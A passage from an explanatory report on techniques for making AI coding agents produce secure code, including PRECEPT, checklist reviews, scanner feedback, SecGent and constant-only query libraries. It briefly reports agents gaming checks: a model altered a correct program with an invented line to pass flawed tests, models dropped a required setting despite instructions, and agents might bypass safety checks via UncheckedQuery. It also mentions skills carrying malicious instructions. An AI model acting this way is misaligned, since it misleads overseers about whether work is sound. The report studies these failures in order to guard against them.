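| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Functional pass rates changed by at most 3.2 points, so the reminder did little harm to functionality. But most answers still failed, and the reminder barely helped when the code had to withhold certain data or avoid contacting certain addresses.

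Sun and colleagues found that a security reminder made agents' code more secure overall, but agents still did worse in projects with insecure examples. Telling agents to be careful about existing code reduced the harm from insecure examples but also the benefit from secure ones.

Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, compared instructions of increasing detail. Three coding agents wrote short Python programs, and the researchers counted how often the code worked but was vulnerable:

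| Instruction | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from an OWASP list | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the specific task | 6.9% |

Only the last two instructions made a measurable difference. The OWASP list directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 tasks, so the agents usually had the information but didn't apply it. The reminder may have helped less than in the previous experiment because all three agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model.

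Guo and colleagues then built PRECEPT, a system that rewrites published principles after an agent fails. A revised principle states when it applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. For example, an early version of a principle on redirects let through `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as another website, so the system had to make the check more precise. PRECEPT keeps a revision only if new runs show an improvement without a clear loss of working code. On new short tasks, the final set of principles raised Codex's secure pass rate from 41.7% to 50.6%, while its functional pass rate stayed at about 51%.

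Even a tested rule can apply too widely. Following one learned principle, the agent filled in templates with Python's `str.format`. Some tasks used placeholders like `{{name}}`, where `str.format` treats the double braces as ordinary characters, so the page displayed `Hello, {Alice}!`.

PRECEPT didn't help in large projects. On 48 SusVibes tasks, Codex had a secure pass rate of 6.9% with or without the principles it had learned from similar tasks. About half of the insecure solutions the researchers examined would have needed project-specific knowledge to be secure. The agent also gave the principles little attention. In the learning runs, it typically made 108 tool calls per task, compared with 9 on the short tasks, and the principles made up 0.11% of its input.

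Agents don't maintain such files themselves. When Guo and colleagues showed agents a failing security test, the agents fixed the vulnerability 85.7% of the time, but in later sessions they introduced the same type of weakness about as often as agents that had never seen the test. No agent had saved a note about the fix. When asked to write one, agents often described only the task they had just done, and the notes helped mainly on close variants of that task.

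A security skill is a package of instructions that an agent can load when a task needs it, so the rules don't have to be included in every session. In the replay experiment, one skill more than halved the share of flaws that returned. But public skills vary in quality, and *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites research in which skills carried malicious instructions. Teams should review downloaded skills as carefully as downloaded code.

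### Asking for a review against a standard

Instructions can also ask the model to check its work against a list. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot (with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) for a small Flask website with registration, login and a page for logged-in users. The site had to use handwritten SQL, so no ORM could parameterise the queries.

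They used four prompts. The basic prompt described only the site's functions, and the second added the word "secure". The third also included a list of rules from the US government's authentication standard, NIST SP 800-63B. In the fourth, the assistant had to report which of these rules its earlier code met fully, partly or not at all, and then fix the gaps. Singh and colleagues read the code and attacked the running sites, for example by trying many passwords in a row. The table shows how many of the five assistants included each protection:

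| Protection | Basic | "Secure" | NIST rules | Review against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Login cookie hidden from scripts | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Automatic logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

All five assistants parameterised their queries from the start, so the rules made no difference to that, but they mattered for protections that the site could work without. The first three prompts also asked for "production-ready" code, and that request had a large effect in the replay experiment. But under the basic prompt, no assistant limited failed logins in this way.

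A model that works through a checklist can easily miss problems the checklist omits. The list didn't mention cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unwanted request, and code from two of the assistants still had no protection against it after the review.

Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting is strictly necessary for comprehensive security. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the review prompt combined a second attempt with a second copy of the rules, and they didn't test either alone. Each result also seems to come from a single program, so small differences could be due to chance.

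### Scanners that check each draft

A scanner can run on every draft, so nobody has to remember to ask for a review. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep each time a model finished a line. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. They compared this with methods that rewrite finished programs. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 73 Python tasks, as judged by another language model:

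| Method | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Output tokens, compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Semgrep alerts during writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| Repairs based on Bandit's reports | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| The model's own reviews, without a scanner | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

Early alerts made code nearly as secure as repeated repairs did, with far fewer tokens. However, every method broke some working programs, and none significantly improved results for two older Qwen models. The benchmark also favoured scanners because its designers had selected tasks that tend to trigger alerts. On another benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the model would have received no warning about the rest.

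An alert can also conflict with the task's requirements. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. The tests then couldn't reach the servers, and DeepSeek's secure pass rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. A team that connects a scanner to an agent can avoid this by turning off rules that conflict with the project.

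The scanner's results are a poor measure of whether such a loop works. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 samples of generated code by hand and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep rated a similar share, 60%, as secure, but it classified only 65% of the individual samples correctly. CodeQL classified 61% correctly, the same accuracy as labelling every sample secure.

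*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a repair loop that rejects any revision that fails a functional test. The loop requires tests, which a new program may not have.

### SecGent: tests before code

SecGent, a system from October 2026, writes its own tests. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, give the example of a JavaScript function that stores a user's value in an HTTP header. When given only the task, Qwen3-Coder-30B didn't check for line breaks in any of five attempts, which allowed response splitting.

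The researchers then gave the model CWE descriptions retrieved by a simple search. The model's code now blocked the attack, but it also required the `Accept-Language` header to contain a single language. It therefore rejected lists that a normal browser may send, such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`, and four of five attempts failed the functional tests for this kind of reason. With SecGent, the model's code rejected only values with line breaks, and four of five attempts were both functional and secure.

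SecGent works in six steps:

1. **Prepare a catalogue.** A language model rewrites 944 CWE records in terms that programmers use. This happens once, before any task arrives.
2. **Find relevant weaknesses.** The header task doesn't mention line breaks, so searching with its text may miss the right record. A model therefore imagines an insecure solution and explains what is wrong with it. SecGent searches with this text as well as the task, and a model chooses the five most relevant of the 20 closest records.
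3. **Write the tests.** A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The tests then stay fixed, so the agent can't adapt them to a faulty program.
4. **Write the code.** A coding agent receives the task and the five records but not the tests.
5. **Run the tests.** The program gets a functional score f and a security score s, each 0 or 1.
6. **Repair the code.** If either test fails, the coding agent sees the error and proposes a repair, at most twice.

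SecGent accepts a repair with scores f′ and s′ only if

f′ ≥ f, s′ ≥ s, and at least one of them is greater.

A change from (0, 1) to (1, 1) therefore passes, but a change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) fails because it makes the program secure by breaking it. In one task, a program had to allow redirects only within `example.com`. The first version blocked both the attacker's `example.com.attacker.com` and the valid address `music.example.com`. The functional test exposed the mistake, and the security test confirmed that the repaired version still blocked the attacker.

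The more elaborate search in step 2 matters. The five selected records included the weakness that the benchmark was testing in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 47.1% for a plain search with the task description. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval's 119 tasks:

| Method | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Simple CWE search | 89.6% | 86.6% |
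| A second agent reviews the code | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| SecGent without repairs | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| SecGent | 92.8% | 92.1% |

About three quarters of SecGent's gain over the plain task description came before any repair. The repairs mainly fixed broken programs. Of the 71 programs across five models that became functional and secure after a repair, 66 hadn't worked before. On a subset of 48 tasks, SecGent reached 93.3%, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code with the same model and a request for secure code.

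The acceptance rule depends on the quality of the tests. One task was to return the output of `ls -l`, which lists the contents of a folder. A generated test wrongly required the output to include the folder's own name, so the model changed a correct program to add an invented line to the list. The new version passed both generated tests, and SecGent accepted it.

SecGent also needs more calls to the model. For n answers, with at most A attempts at writing the tests and B repairs per answer, the maximum is

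A + n(1 + B).

Al Mamun and Uddin set both A and B to 2, so a single answer can take five calls instead of one. Finding the relevant weaknesses takes about four more calls, and every test run needs a fresh container. The average is lower because many programs pass on the first attempt. For example, Sonnet 5.5 needed a repair attempt for only 73 of 595 programs.

CWEval's tasks are very short, so these scores don't show how SecGent would do in a large project. The coding and testing agents can use a CWE record to look for missing authorisation, but they can't learn from it who may read a particular invoice.

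### Libraries that make the unsafe form hard to write

Google's safe-coding approach moves the protection into the library. For SQL, its engineers use a query type that accepts only constant strings, meaning text that a developer wrote in the program. A simplified version in Go looks like this:

```go
package safesql

type constant string              // other packages can't use this name
type Query struct{ text string }

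func New(text constant) Query { return Query{string(text)} }
```

The project's database functions accept a `Query` but not an ordinary string. A developer in another part of the program might try both forms of the customer lookup:

```go
// compiles
safesql.New("SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?")

// doesn't compile
safesql.New("SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
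```

Go automatically converts the text in the first call to the type `constant`. The text in the second call includes the variable `name`, so it is an ordinary string, which Go doesn't convert. The caller can't force the conversion either, because the type's name is hidden. A coding agent that writes the second call gets a compiler error straight away, so it doesn't have to remember a rule about injection.

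This design also works with an allow-list for sort columns. Each permitted column becomes a constant query fragment, and the library needs a function that joins two `Query` values. The joined query still contains only text that developers wrote.

The same principle applies to the other two idioms. Memory-safe languages and hardened libraries supply bounds checks, and deny-by-default routing supplies the login check.

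Some programs need an exception, such as a database console, which has to run whatever SQL its user types. For these cases, the library can offer a function that bypasses the check and has a conspicuous name, such as `UncheckedQuery`. Reviewers can search for that name, and a scanner can flag it with few false alarms because it doesn't have to work out where each string came from.

The model still has to choose the safe library and avoid features that bypass its protections. In one task from Wu, Ge and colleagues, a Java program had to read YAML files from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3's program used the YAML library's shortest call, `new Yaml().load(text)`, which let a file create Java objects of the attacker's choice. It passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The programs from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor` and passed both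 sets. If the shortest call had been safe, Kimi K3's program would probably have passed both too.

This example shows that models differ, but not how often they choose well. A direct test would place agents in a project with a constant-only query type, ask for features such as a sortable customer list, and count how often they used `UncheckedQuery`. After a compiler error, an agent might write a proper query, or it might use `UncheckedQuery` because that is the quickest way to remove the error. A project can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve every new use of `UncheckedQuery`.

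Models also did worse in less popular frameworks on BaxBench, so a company's private library may need clear examples and error messages.

Libraries help least when protection depends on a decision specific to the application. Across the six models that Wu, Ge and colleagues tested without a reminder, the secure pass rate was 34.3% for memory safety, 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the code had to avoid exposing information. A constant-only query type guarantees that the database runs the query the developer wrote, but the code will still compile if that query returns every customer's invoices.
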